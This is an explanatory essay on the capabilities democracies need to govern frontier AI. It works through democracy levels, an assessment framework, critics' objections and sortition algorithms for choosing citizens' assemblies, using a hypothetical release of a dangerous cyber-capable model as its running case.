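# The capabilities democracies need to govern advanced AI

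## What democratic control of advanced AI requires

A small number of companies, called frontier developers, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In 2026 these companies made the largest decisions about the technology themselves. They paused training, released some models and shelved others, largely under their own safety rules. Democratic control of advanced AI would give the people who live with the results a share in such decisions, through processes that treat them as equals.

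To control advanced AI, democracies need democratic capabilities as well as the desire for control. A democratic capability is something that a democratic system must be able to do reliably. Suppose a developer's tests show that a new model has crossed a danger threshold, a level of ability at which the company itself considers serious harm possible. The company wants to release the model with safeguards, but agrees to let the public decide. Someone would have to frame a question that people can answer, find participants who resemble the public and explain the test results to them. The group would have to finish before a competitor's release made its answer pointless, and someone would have to make the company comply if the group refused the release.

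### What "democratic" means

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition from the philosophers Christiano and Bajaj, who call a way of deciding together democratic if it has "a kind of equality among the participants at an essential stage". In an election, that stage is the vote, even though the candidates may differ enormously in money and fame. In a process that picks its members by lottery, equality starts with everyone's equal chance of being picked.

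A unilateral authority is a person, company or government body that can decide a matter without anyone else's approval. A democratic system consists of several democratic processes and institutions that work together and check one another. The remit of a democratic process is the question put to it and the limits on what it may decide.

Much of the work on AI concerns processes that use sortition, the choice of decision-makers by lottery, usually with adjustments so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, region and so on. A citizens' assembly is a group of this kind that learns about a question, discusses it and makes recommendations or decisions. A deliberative poll also starts from a random sample, but its product is a survey: organisers ask the sample for its opinions before and after it has studied and discussed the question. According to the AI & Democracy Foundation's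 *Frequently asked questions*, such groups typically have tens to hundreds of members, and the more intense processes may take over forty hours of each member's time. (The Foundation is a Californian non-profit that Aviv Ovadya, the first author of the 2025 paper, heads.)

Companies and programmers often use "democratising AI" to mean making models cheap or free to use, or publishing them so that anyone can run and alter a copy. Wider access spreads a model's benefits, but it gives nobody a say in whether the model should exist or what it should refuse to do. A developer that published a dangerous model would make AI more accessible while making a decision alone that affects everyone. *Reimagining Democracy for AI* (Ovadya, 2023) points out that nobody can take back an open system once it is public, so a single actor could permanently change the situation of the whole planet.

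A process can be equal at one stage but not at others. For example, a company could hold a fair lottery and vote but choose the question, the briefing papers and the date itself. Ovadya and colleagues acknowledge that democracy usually also includes human rights, the rule of law and checks between institutions. They also give two examples from Meta, the company that owns Facebook, of processes that have power or equality without the other. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual posts, but its designers did not set out to represent the public. Meta also runs Community Forums, which aim to be representative but whose conclusions only inform the company.

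Other organisations define democracy more broadly. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A Roadmap to Democratic AI* starts from adaptive and accountable institutions. The AI & Democracy Foundation's *What do you mean by democracy?* (2026) defines democracy as a "governance architecture" for sharing power, meant to stop any single entity, human or AI, from disempowering everyone else. The narrower definition is more practical because an observer can apply it to one process at a time, whereas the broader ones describe what a whole democratic system is for.

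### Why decide democratically at all

Philosophers usually defend democracy on three grounds, which Ovadya and colleagues apply to AI. One is that democracy makes the use of power legitimate, meaning that people have reason to accept a decision even if they dislike it. People who never use a dangerous AI model may still bear some of its risk, and may ask why they should. The company's judgment that the risk is acceptable gives them little reason to accept it, because the company earns revenue from the model. They have more reason to accept the decision if a group of people like them heard the evidence and made it, and if they know that this happened.

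Another reason for democratic control is to protect people from domination. Philip Pettit, whom the paper cites, holds that a person lacks freedom when someone else can interfere with them at will, even if that power is never used. On this view, a developer that always chose wisely would still dominate the public if nobody could stop it from choosing otherwise. Meeting this standard requires more than the argument from legitimacy does, because a company that consults an assembly but remains free to ignore it keeps all its power.

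The remaining argument is that many people may decide better than a few. *AI and Democratic Publics* reports that advocates of sortition argue that a large, varied group chosen at random brings together knowledge that no small circle has, and avoids some of the polarisation of ordinary politics. This argument applies only partly to AI, because a few laboratories and agencies hold the knowledge of whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The public's knowledge is relevant to other questions, such as which harms people could live with and who would suffer them. The AI & Democracy Foundation similarly gives questions of value to deliberative groups and most technical questions to experts, though it concedes that nobody can separate the two completely. It also says that randomly chosen groups have a good record even in highly technical fields, and cites Sciencewise, a publicly funded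 British programme. This is an advocate's claim, since the Foundation exists to promote such processes.

Not everyone accepts that these arguments apply to AI companies. Libertarians say that people should choose for themselves how to use AI. Ovadya and colleagues agree for most decisions, but make exceptions for choices that have large effects on third parties and for situations in which users cannot easily switch to another system. Releasing a dangerous model plainly falls under the first exception.

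A harder objection is that elected governments already exist and should simply regulate AI. Ovadya and colleagues reply that governments are slower than developers, have less access to the relevant information, and lack authority beyond their borders, and that politicians may want to entrench themselves too. This is a fair case for adding to what governments do, but a weaker one for relying on processes that companies set up, because a company can abolish them unless a law or contract prevents it.

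Defenders of shareholder control hold that profit-seeking firms serve society best. The paper argues that this is true only when firms pay for the harm they cause others, which generally takes government action. It adds that democratic processes would cost companies less than forced reorganisation, late compliance with regulation or a loss of public trust. This is a prediction, and a company that expects none of these outcomes has little reason to act on it.

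### Five strains on existing institutions

Democracies already regulate medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants. Advanced AI puts particular strain on their institutions because of its speed, its technical opacity, the conflicts of interest among those who decide, its effects across borders, and the power it gives whoever controls it.

An AI developer can change its plans faster than a legislature can respond. It also knows more about its model than any outsider, so anyone judging whether the model should be released must get the facts from the developer, which wants to release it. Taking longer to examine the evidence helps outsiders understand the model but puts them further behind the developer. Ovadya wrote in 2023 that AI was advancing far faster than the field that designs new democratic processes, even though that field had momentum.

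Conflicts of interest affect governments as well as companies. According to the AI & Democracy Foundation's *About* page, politicians and corporations would have to make decisions that their incentives discourage, and to give up the possibility of immense power. A developer loses revenue if it holds a model back, and a government may want the same model for its army or police. Ovadya resisted the simple remedy of letting governments control the companies because political leaders, elected or not, have their own motives for staying in power.

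The effects of advanced AI also cross borders. People in a country with no frontier developer may suffer from a release they had no chance to oppose, and one country's ban does little if a laboratory elsewhere publishes a similar system. But a worldwide process has its own problems, such as the need for translation and the lack, in some regions, of a good list from which to draw participants by lottery. Ovadya warned against overreach and would reserve global agreements for matters that significantly affect everyone.

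Winning a dispute over a very capable AI system might give a company or government the means to ignore later rulings, whereas winning a dispute over a mining permit only gives a company a mine. Control of such an AI system could lead to power concentration, where a few people or organisations decide what happens to everyone else without effective checks. A democratic process that works well today may therefore become unable to govern the company or government that controls the AI.

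### How the idea developed

In the October 2023 issue of the *Journal of Democracy*, Ovadya called for "democratic infrastructure", not yet using the term "democratic capabilities", and argued that democratic capacity should grow along with technological power. He saw two bad futures. In one, companies or authoritarian states alone control very powerful systems. In the other, everyone has unrestricted access to them, and some people use it to cause irreversible harm.

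Ovadya's solution relied on four developments: groups chosen by lottery, AI tools to help them, specialist organisations that run such processes for others, and companies that submit their own policies to these processes. Companies had little experience of doing so. A pilot that Ovadya had helped to set up at Twitter stalled when the company changed hands in 2022. Meta had gone further and run a deliberation across 32 countries in 19 languages, which Ovadya called valuable but far from perfect, including in how democratic it was. OpenAI had begun to fund ten projects, and Ovadya advised the programme. He concluded that every part of these processes needed massive improvement before they could handle urgent AI questions worldwide.

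In the 2025 paper, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Ovadya and 13 co-authors turned that general call into a framework. It has a scale of democracy levels, from L0 to L5, for how much of a decision has passed from a unilateral authority to a democratic system, and a set of dimensions for judging whether the system is good enough to hold that much power. They borrowed the idea of levels from self-driving cars, where control also passes in steps from a driver to a machine. In both cases, a system that takes over before it is ready can do harm. A binding vote by badly informed people is worse than a badly informed recommendation, because the authority can still reject a recommendation.

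The AI & Democracy Foundation's Democratic Capabilities Gap Map builds on this work. According to the Foundation's description, reproduced in the Living Library's *The Democratic Capabilities Gap Map*, the map tracks, for each dimension, the capabilities deliberative systems need to cope with AI, the research questions that stand in the way, and the products nobody has built yet. The Foundation's *Strategy* page calls it a "living map" for researchers, builders and funders. The current version mainly serves representative deliberation.

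The *Democratic System Card Template*, a form for assessing a democratic system, includes a fictional example that illustrates a gap. In the example, members of a British citizens' assembly on AI would benefit from mapping out scenarios and forecasting the effects of their proposals, but the available time and technology limit both. The missing capability would be better forecasting, the research question would be how to make forecasts that lay people can use, and the missing product would be a working tool.

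Other work uses the phrase "democratic capabilities" to describe citizens. In *Democratic Capabilities*, Parry uses it for the real freedoms and opportunities that let people take part in democratic life, and explicitly distinguishes these from skills. The underlying European project, INSPIRE, interviewed fifty people who work in public participation in ten countries. Asked which groups benefit, interviewees often said that everyone should, but that in practice the organising institutions and already active citizens gain most. Parry looks for remedies outside the meeting room as well as inside it, such as a legal right to take leave from work to participate. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) examines citizens' capacity to deliberate, which is closer to a skill, and how technology might strengthen it. Both kinds of capability affect who accepts an invitation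 to an assembly and what they can do there, but here the term means what an institution must be able to do.

### The thirteen dimensions

Ovadya and colleagues sort their dimensions into three groups. Process quality concerns how the decision is made, delegation concerns the authority that hands over the decision, and trust concerns conditions in the outside world. The right-hand column below applies each dimension to the invented release case.

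| Group | Dimension | What it measures | In the release case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process quality | Representation | How well key decisions represent the population concerned | Do people who bear the risk help to draft the options as well as vote on them? |
| | Informedness | How far the decision takes critical information into account | Have participants seen the developer's test results? |
| | Deliberation | Whether participants consider the matter or merely react | Is there time to get beyond first impressions? |
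| | Substantiveness | Whether the decision is concrete and consequential | Could an engineer carry out the answer as it stands? |
| | Robustness | How the process stands up to poor conditions, manipulation and false claims | What if the developer lobbies the members? |
| | Legibility | Whether outsiders can find, understand and verify what happened | Can a journalist trace how the group reached its answer? |
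| Delegation | Integration | How well the authority fits the process into its operations | Does the release schedule leave room for the decision? |
| | Ability to bind | Whether the authority can tie itself technically and legally | Could anything stop a release that the group has refused? |
| | Commitment | What the authority has promised, internally, privately and publicly | Has the developer said in public that it will obey a "no"? |
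| Trust | Awareness | Whether the public knows of the process and how it works | Has anyone outside the industry heard of it? |
| | Participation | Whether people are willing and able to take part | Who turns the invitation down, and why? |
| | Accountability | Whether outside watchdogs monitor the process and its results | Who checks what the developer does afterwards? |
| | Buy-in | Whether the public and key stakeholders accept the process and the decision | Do those who wanted the opposite answer accept this one? |

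An assessor describes the system on each dimension, answers a set of guiding questions, and then judges how much power the system can be trusted with in its context. That judgement is qualitative, so two careful assessors may disagree.

The fictional British assembly shows why it helps to assess the dimensions separately. Its 100 members spend 60 hours on the risks of AI persuasion, with independent facilitators and a range of experts. The assembly does well on deliberation, but it has two weaknesses that more discussion would not fix. It does badly on ability to bind, because the government cannot legally commit members of parliament to a result. And although the government promises to carry out the recommendations it accepts as far as possible, nobody will know for years whether it has done so.

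Elections count as democratic processes under the paper's definition, but the paper draws mainly on deliberative processes, and its dimensions fit those best. The AI & Democracy Foundation calls deliberation one instrument within a larger democratic infrastructure, and governing advanced AI requires some of the other instruments too. Accountability, as the framework defines it, covers watchdogs who follow a process and its results, but it barely addresses how an inspector would find out that a developer had secretly trained a dangerous model. Ability to bind concerns whether an authority can commit itself, whereas dividing power has to constrain an authority that doesn't want to be constrained. Agreements between states also need verification, so that each party can tell whether the others are complying, and a well-run assembly in each country would not provide it.

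## Choosing which decisions to hand over, and how much power to transfer

Developers and governments make far too many decisions about AI for the public to take part in all of them. Ovadya and colleagues argue that the moral case for handing a decision over is stronger when it harms or benefits third parties in ways the unilateral authority does not experience itself, when the people affected cannot easily or reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the resources a democratic system requires. They take no position on exactly which decisions belong to the public.

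The table applies these conditions to six decisions. Ovadya and colleagues mention four of them as examples (all except the app and the cyberattack) but do not rate them, so the ratings are only one interpretation of the conditions.

| Decision | Does it affect third parties? | Can they opt out? | Do the stakes justify the cost? | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The layout of a chatbot's app | Hardly | Yes | No | The company |
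| A major change to a chatbot on which many people have come to depend | Mostly its users | With difficulty | Only for the largest products | The company, after asking users |
| Rules on how far a model may try to persuade people | Yes, because persuaded people vote | No | Yes | A democratic process |
| Whether AI agents can be legal persons | Yes, everyone who deals with them | No | Yes | The legislature, perhaps with an assembly's advice |
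| Cutting off a model during a cyberattack | Yes | No | No, because hours of delay would do more harm | The company or a public agency, under rules agreed beforehand |
| The conditions for releasing a dangerous model | Yes, including people who never use it | No | Yes | A democratic process |

The cyberattack meets the first two conditions as clearly as the release does. It fails the third because a democratic process is slow, and in an emergency the delay outweighs everything else. The public could still help write the emergency rules in advance.

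### Five roles and six levels

In the release case, suppose the new model can find and exploit weaknesses in widely used software with little human help. The developer has trained it to refuse such requests, but testers have sometimes got round the refusals. Security firms want the model so that they can repair their customers' software. Hospitals and water companies would suffer if attackers used it. A competitor expects to have something similar in about three months. May the developer release the model, and if so, on what conditions?

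Ovadya and colleagues define their democracy levels by five roles that a unilateral authority can pass to a democratic system. Each level adds one role to those passed on at the level below.

| Level | Role that passes | What happens in the release case |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | The developer decides under its own safety rules. |
| L1 | Informing the decision | The developer asks an assembly for advice, on a question that the developer has written, and interprets the answer as it likes. |
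| L2 | Specifying the decision | The assembly writes conditions that engineers can apply as they stand. The conditions take effect unless the developer amends or vetoes them on grounds, or by a procedure, fixed in advance. |
| L3 | Making the decision binding | The developer has no veto. Only a procedure set up beforehand can find that a condition is impossible to carry out. |
| L4 | Initiating the process | When a model crosses the threshold, an assembly meets whether or not the developer wants one. |
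| L5 | Governing the process itself | Democratic bodies that check one another also decide where the threshold lies, when an assembly meets and how it works. |

The step from L1 to L2 is easy to underrate. Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project gathered principles for a model from members of the public, but it reached only L1 because the company decided afterwards how to edit and use the principles. According to Ovadya and colleagues, it could have counted as L2 if Anthropic had set criteria in advance for accepting and rejecting principles.

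One company can also use different levels for different decisions, and can make a transfer temporary. It might accept an L3 decision for two years, or until a model passes a particular test.

Transferring a high level of power is dangerous when the process is poor. Suppose the assembly sees only the developer's summary of its tests, which omits the attempts that got past the model's refusals, and approves the release on mild conditions. At L1, a safety team that noticed the omission could urge the company to disregard the advice, and the company would remain answerable for what it did. At L3, the mild conditions would stand, and a developer eager to release could answer critics by pointing to the vote. The assembly could also be too strict. If it believed a competitor's exaggerated warnings, it might ban a model that hospitals need for repairing their systems, and nobody could correct the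 error until the ban expired. Ovadya and colleagues expect a public backlash when a process has more power than its quality justifies, which would make the next transfer harder.

They therefore use the context of a decision to suggest which level to aim for, and a system card to show whether a particular process is good enough for that level. If the process falls short, the authority has to improve it or transfer less power.

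### A level for the release case

Ovadya and colleagues provide the Levels Decision Tool to help with the judgement about context. It lists questions, with arrows showing whether a "yes" favours a higher level, a lower one, or either, depending on the circumstances. The tool has no weights or scores, so users have to balance the answers themselves.

In the release case, concerns about legitimacy are a reason to choose a high level of power transfer. People outside the company bear much of the risk, and many would distrust any decision the developer made. Powerful groups also want different things: security firms want the model soon, hospitals want to keep it from attackers, and investors want revenue. Under the tool, such a conflict is a reason to choose a higher level if it leads to inaction, because a company that cannot please everyone may attract less criticism if a fair process has made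 the choice.

High uncertainty also favours a higher level, but complex interdependencies favour a lower one, and the release involves both. For example, a condition that protected users' privacy might disable the monitoring that catches attackers.

An emergency is a reason to choose a lower level of power transfer. A planned release is not an emergency, but because of its competitor, the developer has a deadline of about three months. That is enough time for a purpose-built process, but not for the most elaborate ones. An assembly like the fictional British one takes 6,000 hours of citizens' time, not counting the time of organisers and experts. A frontier developer can fund that once, but L4 and L5 require money every year.

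None of the company processes that Ovadya and colleagues describe gives the public a binding say over a release. The first developer to offer one may earn respect and attention, but will also run into problems that nobody has foreseen.

On balance, L2 suits a first attempt. At L1 the developer could read a cautious recommendation as consent, and few people would trust its reading when it profits from the release. At L3 the decision would depend entirely on an untried process that uses facts the developer supplies. The value of L2 depends on the grounds for the veto, which the developer should be able to use only to delay or restrict a release further, for instance when new tests reveal a danger that the assembly did not know about. The assembly's refusal would then hold, but its approval would not force anyone to release a model that turned out to be worse than expected. This one-way veto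 fits the risks because a delayed model can still be released later, while a release cannot always be undone. A refusal should also lapse after a fixed period, perhaps six months, so that a mistaken one does not keep the model from security firms permanently.

A serious weakness of this arrangement is that the developer still chooses whether to call an assembly, and may never call another after one refusal. L4 would remove that choice by triggering assemblies automatically, so it is the sensible goal once a few assemblies have shown that they can handle the question.

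### Objections to a public decision

Users should choose for themselves about most AI products. Ovadya and colleagues make exceptions for harm to others, for difficulty in switching, and for cases in which what people do differs sharply from what they would want on reflection. For example, someone may spend hours a day with a flattering chatbot and wish they didn't. The third exception needs care because a majority could use it to overrule adults about almost any habit. The release case does not need it, because harm to others is enough to justify an exception.

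The case for leaving AI to elected governments is stronger. Ovadya and colleagues reply in part that companies can try out new processes faster, and that governments could adopt the ones that work. They also intend the levels for regulators, so a public agency could hand a decision to an assembly, as a company could. Low public trust is a problem for both governments and companies. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) reports that nearly eight in ten Americans think it urgent for the government to pursue AI regulation, but that in one survey they trusted independent experts more than either the federal government or the industry. Rose, who worked on Meta's public deliberations, concludes that governments and companies should turn to the public.

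But distrust of government is a poor reason to trust an assembly that a company has set up. In *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) reviewed the ten projects that OpenAI funded in 2023 and interviewed some of the teams. They found that the projects shared several mostly unspoken assumptions, and encourage other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry. Governments should have the final authority. A company's process is a stopgap for matters that the law leaves to the company.

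The release decision should not rest with shareholders, because a developer does not pay for most of the damage that attackers do with its model. Ovadya and colleagues also call shareholder pressure slow and blunt. They point to "universal owners", very large investors with holdings across the whole economy, who lose money elsewhere when one company harms others. Such investors may therefore welcome outside control, but a founder whose wealth is all in one developer does not have that reason to.

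Other critics fear that public decisions would slow AI down and let autocracies overtake democracies. Ovadya and colleagues answer that well-designed processes need not be slow, and that governing AI democratically demonstrates the values democracies want to defend. The second answer doesn't address the fear, because a country can set a good example and still fall behind. A more relevant answer is that if an assembly holds back a public release, the developer still has the model, and the government can still use it to protect its networks. An assembly that meets while the developer is running its own safety tests may also add little delay. A long refusal would cost the developer revenue that pays for its next model, which is another reason for a time limit. The objection is stronger against public control of training, because a pause in training would limit the country's own AI capabilities.

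Laypeople cannot judge whether a model can break into a hospital's network, and Ovadya and colleagues do not want them to try. Rose, like the AI & Democracy Foundation, would leave values to the public and technical work to experts. But nobody can separate the two completely. In the release case, testers who report that safeguards block most attacks have already chosen which attacks to try, so whoever selects the tests can steer the assembly's answer. This is a good argument for independent testers, but not for letting testers decide how much risk is acceptable, since a software specialist has no special knowledge of how much danger patients should bear so that other people can have a better tool.

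### Critics of the whole approach

*Against “Democratizing AI”* (Himmelreich, 2022) opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI. Himmelreich argues that legitimacy doesn't require this, that it duplicates existing governance, and that it uses so many resources that it leads to injustices. He also thinks broad participation creates its own moral blind spots and is the wrong remedy for the injustices that motivate its supporters. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. For the release case, that might mean a public agency that holds hearings, publishes its reasons and answers to elected politicians.

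His objection about duplication holds where a regulator can already block a release, but where the law leaves the decision to the developer, an assembly would duplicate nothing. His objection about resources is strongest against using participation for every decision. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* also warns of excessive cost and a heavy burden on participants. It recommends indirect democratic oversight instead, though it accepts that AI could make deliberation easier. Both arguments support a strict reading of the third condition, under which most decisions stay with whoever makes them now.

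On legitimacy, Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) argue in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* that developers can treat the people their systems affect as equals only by listening to them, whether or not the results improve. Among other evidence, they cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which groups used an algorithm to divide goods. Participants did not see the algorithm as fairer when they were told how it worked, but they did when they could discuss and change the outcome, even though 80% of the groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that participants may have seen it as fairer because they discovered that the division was already the best available.

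Even on their interpretation, the experiment only partly supports them, because everyone in it had a voice. In an assembly of 100, only the members have a voice, and millions of other people have to accept what they decide. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) describe eight sceptical arguments as misconceptions, but grant that democratising AI may have real drawbacks.

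Lafont (2017) considers the position of those millions in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*. She argues that a political system becomes less democratic when small deliberative groups receive the power to decide, even if they decide well. Advocates of such groups say that deliberation filters out ignorance and manipulation, and that random selection makes the group resemble the population. In her view, neither virtue justifies giving the group the power to decide.

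A group chosen to mirror the population might be given a decision because its members judge well, or because they are like everyone else. If the reason is good judgment, such a group is very unlikely to always be the best choice. Experts might do better, or a group that included foreigners, or one that excluded biased people as a jury does. Choosing people for their judgment also implies that ordinary voters, who have not deliberated, should not decide elections. If the reason is that the members are like everyone else, deliberation can undermine it, because it changes their minds and they may no longer think like the people they are supposed to mirror.

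Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, uses "blind deference" to describe people handing over a decision with no reason to expect it to match the one they would have made after informing themselves and thinking it through. A voter who picks a representative by tossing a coin defers blindly, but one who picks a representative for her political views does not, even if the voter knows nothing about the technical details. Free consent does not solve the problem, since people who authorise a dictator do not live in a democracy merely because they can withdraw the authority later.

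Lafont's argument is weaker for release decisions than for ordinary legislation, because without an assembly, citizens defer to a developer that they did not choose and that profits from the release. If the assembly publishes its reasons and the result of its vote, citizens can see whether it took their concerns seriously, so their deference is no longer wholly blind. But the argument weighs heavily against L5 and against any plan to replace legislatures with assemblies. Lafont does not want to abolish assemblies, but she prefers to use them in ways that strengthen debate among citizens at large and leave the decision with those citizens.

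Part of the dispute comes from the word "democratic". AI companies use "democratisation" to mean wider access, wider sharing of profits and shared governance, and *Democratising AI* (2023) points out that these aims can conflict. For example, if the public has a say in governance, it may choose to restrict access that independent developers need.

Masley's *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* describes a more troubling ambiguity between two kinds of democracy. In a pluralist democracy, people with very different beliefs share control over their government without forcing one way of life on each other. In what he calls a homogenising democracy, the majority's values apply to everything. He imagines a town, 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim, that votes on every new building, so the Muslims would probably never get a mosque. He sees the same impulse in opponents of data centres who say that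 nobody wants AI, although about a quarter of Americans say they use chatbots daily. He also doubts that majorities should set the views of AI models, since a model that matched the median American would be unsure about evolution.

The three conditions don't protect the mosque from hostile neighbours, who could claim that it affects them, that they cannot avoid it, and that nothing matters more than religion. A democratic process therefore needs limits on what it can decide, to protect rights regardless of the three conditions. Masley himself accepts democratic control over extreme dangers, and compares it to having a say in whether one's neighbours may have nuclear weapons. Releasing a model that can attack hospitals is plausibly such a danger.

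Pluralism also requires the company to tolerate members with contested views. Masley reproduces an interview in which Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, describes an ethics board that Google set up with nine independent members and no legal power to block anything. One member was the conservative president of the Heritage Foundation, a think tank. After protests against her, other members resigned, and the board collapsed within a week. A lottery would bring in many people with views like hers, so a developer has to decide before the draw whether it can accept their votes.

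Some political scientists think the emphasis on lotteries is a mistake. In their view, assemblies are based on the assumption that people can set their interests aside and reason together, whereas real politics is a contest between organised groups. People form their opinions in families, churches, unions and parties. They accept defeat because their group will be there to fight the next round, and they learn to compromise with opponents they will meet again. These scholars would study how AI affects these lasting groups, and would use occasional deliberation only as a supplement to them.

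In the United States, for example, an algorithm ranks patients for donated kidneys, so the weight it gives to age or medical history can decide who lives. When a new algorithm was proposed, doctors and scientists dominated the early debate, but they later had to include patients and donors' families. After a decade of argument, most of those involved could accept the result.

A decade is far too long for a release decision, and organised groups have biases of their own. In Britain and the United States, poorer citizens vote less than richer ones and take less part in political organisations, an imbalance that a well-run lottery can correct. But these critics are right that an assembly, unlike a patients' association or a trade union, dissolves once it has reported. If the developer quietly weakens the conditions a year later, the members have no organisation through which to fight back.

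### What elections and legislatures do that assemblies cannot

In an election, every adult citizen can help choose who governs and later help vote them out. Voters can also pick a candidate because they share her aims, which is why Lafont does not count a vote for a representative as blind deference. Voters cannot remove the members of a citizens' assembly, who return to their ordinary lives afterwards. This frees members from donors and campaigns, but it also means they face no penalty for a bad decision.

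Legislatures have powers that no company can give to an assembly. They can make rules for every developer in the country, including the company's closest competitors, and enforce them with inspections and penalties. They also weigh public purposes against each other when they pass a budget, while an assembly on AI considers only the question in its remit. Because political parties last, legislators can make deals that cover several issues and several years.

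Assemblies are better at giving one difficult question many hours of attention, and their members do not face re-election. That makes them useful when legislators have a conflict of interest or lack the time to study each new model. In the release case, a legislature could define the threshold, require developers to submit any model that crosses it, protect basic rights and fund independent tests. An assembly would then decide what risk is acceptable for each submitted model, and on what conditions. If voters disliked the arrangement, they could elect a legislature to change it.

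## Selecting people who represent the public

People outside the release assembly have more reason to accept its decision if its members resemble them. Most people decline invitations to serve, so organisers cannot simply seat 100 people drawn from a population register. They instead hold two lotteries, one to decide whom to invite and another to choose the panel from those who volunteer.

### Defining the population

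Organisers must first decide which public the assembly represents. A developer may want to draw from its own users, because it already has a list of them. That would be reasonable for a change to a chatbot. In the release case, it would leave out patients who never use the model but would suffer if someone used it to attack their hospital. A list of accounts also counts some people twice. For a decision about AI in one workplace, the staff are the obvious population, although a payroll omits contractors. For the release case, the country's residents are the best choice, because anyone may need a hospital. People abroad could suffer too, but a worldwide lottery would take longer than the three months available.

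Future people cannot take part, and simulating them with a language model would only add guesses about what they want. Organisers can ask witnesses to argue for future people's interests, or lower the minimum age for members, since young members will live with the consequences longest.

Organizers also need a list of the population to draw from, and every list omits someone. Spada and Peixoto (2025) note in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies* that even official registers may lack immigrants, homeless people and non-voters. Ireland's assembly of 2016 to 2018 took only people on the electoral register. Its principles let it hear from emigrants and under-18s, but neither group had seats.

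### Inviting people and collecting volunteers

How organisers invite people depends on who holds the list of residents. In Germany the municipalities keep the registers, so organisers must choose towns before they can choose people. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) offers algorithms for deciding how many invitation letters to send to each town. French organisers have dialled random telephone numbers, and Irish recruiters knocked on doors.

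If the organisers of the release assembly send 10,000 letters and 3% of the recipients accept, they will have 300 volunteers for 100 seats. That rate would be normal. Spada and Peixoto found a median acceptance rate of 4% among 343 cases in a database kept by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and nine in ten cases were below 11%. They warn that organisers count acceptance differently. For a British assembly on Brexit in 2017, recruiters contacted 5,000 people, of whom 2,742 expressed interest and 1,155 agreed to enter the pool. The acceptance rate was therefore 55% if it counts everyone who expressed interest, or 23% if it counts only those who agreed to enter the pool.

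People who volunteer for a citizens' assembly differ from those who decline. EPFL, a Swiss technical university, could measure part of this difference because it sent a survey with its invitations to an assembly on AI. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), 734 of the 7,000 people invited answered the survey, and 177 of those were willing and able to attend for four days. University graduates made up 44% of respondents and 49% of volunteers, while people on the political right (8 to 10 on a scale of 10) made up 11% of respondents and 7% of volunteers. The true skew may have been larger, because nine in ten of those invited did not answer the survey.

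Few studies have examined why people refuse. Spada and Peixoto cite a study by Jacquet that found six reasons: a preference for private life, doubts about one's own political competence, dislike of public meetings, clashes with other commitments, alienation from politics, and a belief that the assembly would change nothing. Some of these reasons could affect the release decision. People who are alienated from politics may also distrust a developer's safeguards, so an assembly without them could be too willing to approve the release, even if its members matched the public in age and region.

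### Drawing the panel

Organisers correct the skew they can see by setting quotas, which are upper and lower limits on the number of members with a given feature. For example, a panel of 100 might need 49 to 51 women. Suppose 180 of the 300 volunteers are graduates, but only 35% of the population are. If graduates get 35 seats, each graduate has a 19% chance of selection (35 out of 180), while each non-graduate has a 54% chance (65 out of 120). Without quotas, every volunteer would have a 33% chance, but the panel would probably have about 60 graduates.

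When quotas cover only one feature, organisers can hold a separate lottery in each group. Real assemblies set quotas for several features, such as sex, age, region, education and political opinion, and finding even one panel that meets them all can be a hard computing problem. Older algorithms filled the seats one by one, each time choosing at random among people whose selection seemed unlikely to break a quota later. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, tested one of these, called Legacy, on data from ten real panels. The panel with the most volunteers had 1,727 for 110 seats, so an equal chance would have been 6.4%, but Legacy gave at least one volunteer a chance of 0.03% or less. The people it almost never chose had many features that were common among the volunteers.

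Flanigan and colleagues start with the chances instead. Their method assigns a probability λ(P) to each panel P that meets the quotas. A volunteer's chance of selection is then the sum of the probabilities of all the panels that include them:

π(i) = Σ λ(P), over all panels P that contain volunteer i.

The volunteers' chances add up to the number of seats, so raising one person's chance lowers someone else's. The leximin rule makes the lowest chance as high as possible, then the second-lowest, and so on. Suppose three volunteers compete for one seat, and the available lotteries give them chances of 10%, 30% and 60%; 20%, 20% and 60%; or 20%, 30% and 50%. Leximin picks the third lottery. There are too many possible panels to list, so the program starts with a few and keeps adding the panel that would most improve fairness, until no addition helps. In the panel of 110, leximin raised the lowest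 chance to 2.6%. Across the ten panels, the lowest chance was between 26% and 65% of what each volunteer would have if all chances were equal.

Leximin has a weakness that matters when powerful companies care about the result. It puts no limit on high chances, so a volunteer who guesses which features are scarce can falsely claim them and become certain of a seat. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, propose a rule called Goldilocks that controls both ends. In its simplest form, it minimises

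(highest chance ÷ average chance) + (average chance ÷ lowest chance).

A perfectly equal lottery scores 2, and the example with graduates scores about 3.3. On real data, Goldilocks brought both the lowest and the highest chances of selection close to the best possible values.

Another drawback of leximin is that it spreads the probability over only a few panels, so some volunteers may nearly always appear together. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) instead gives every valid panel the same probability. The method is easy to explain as drawing 100 names from the pool, checking the quotas, and starting again if the panel fails, though the actual program reaches the same result faster. It worked on 78 of 86 real selection problems. It was also more likely than leximin-type algorithms to represent groups without a quota, though volunteers' chances of selection were less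 equal. For the release case, Goldilocks is the better choice, because security firms and competitors would have a motive to get their own people onto the panel.

### What a vote of 100 people shows

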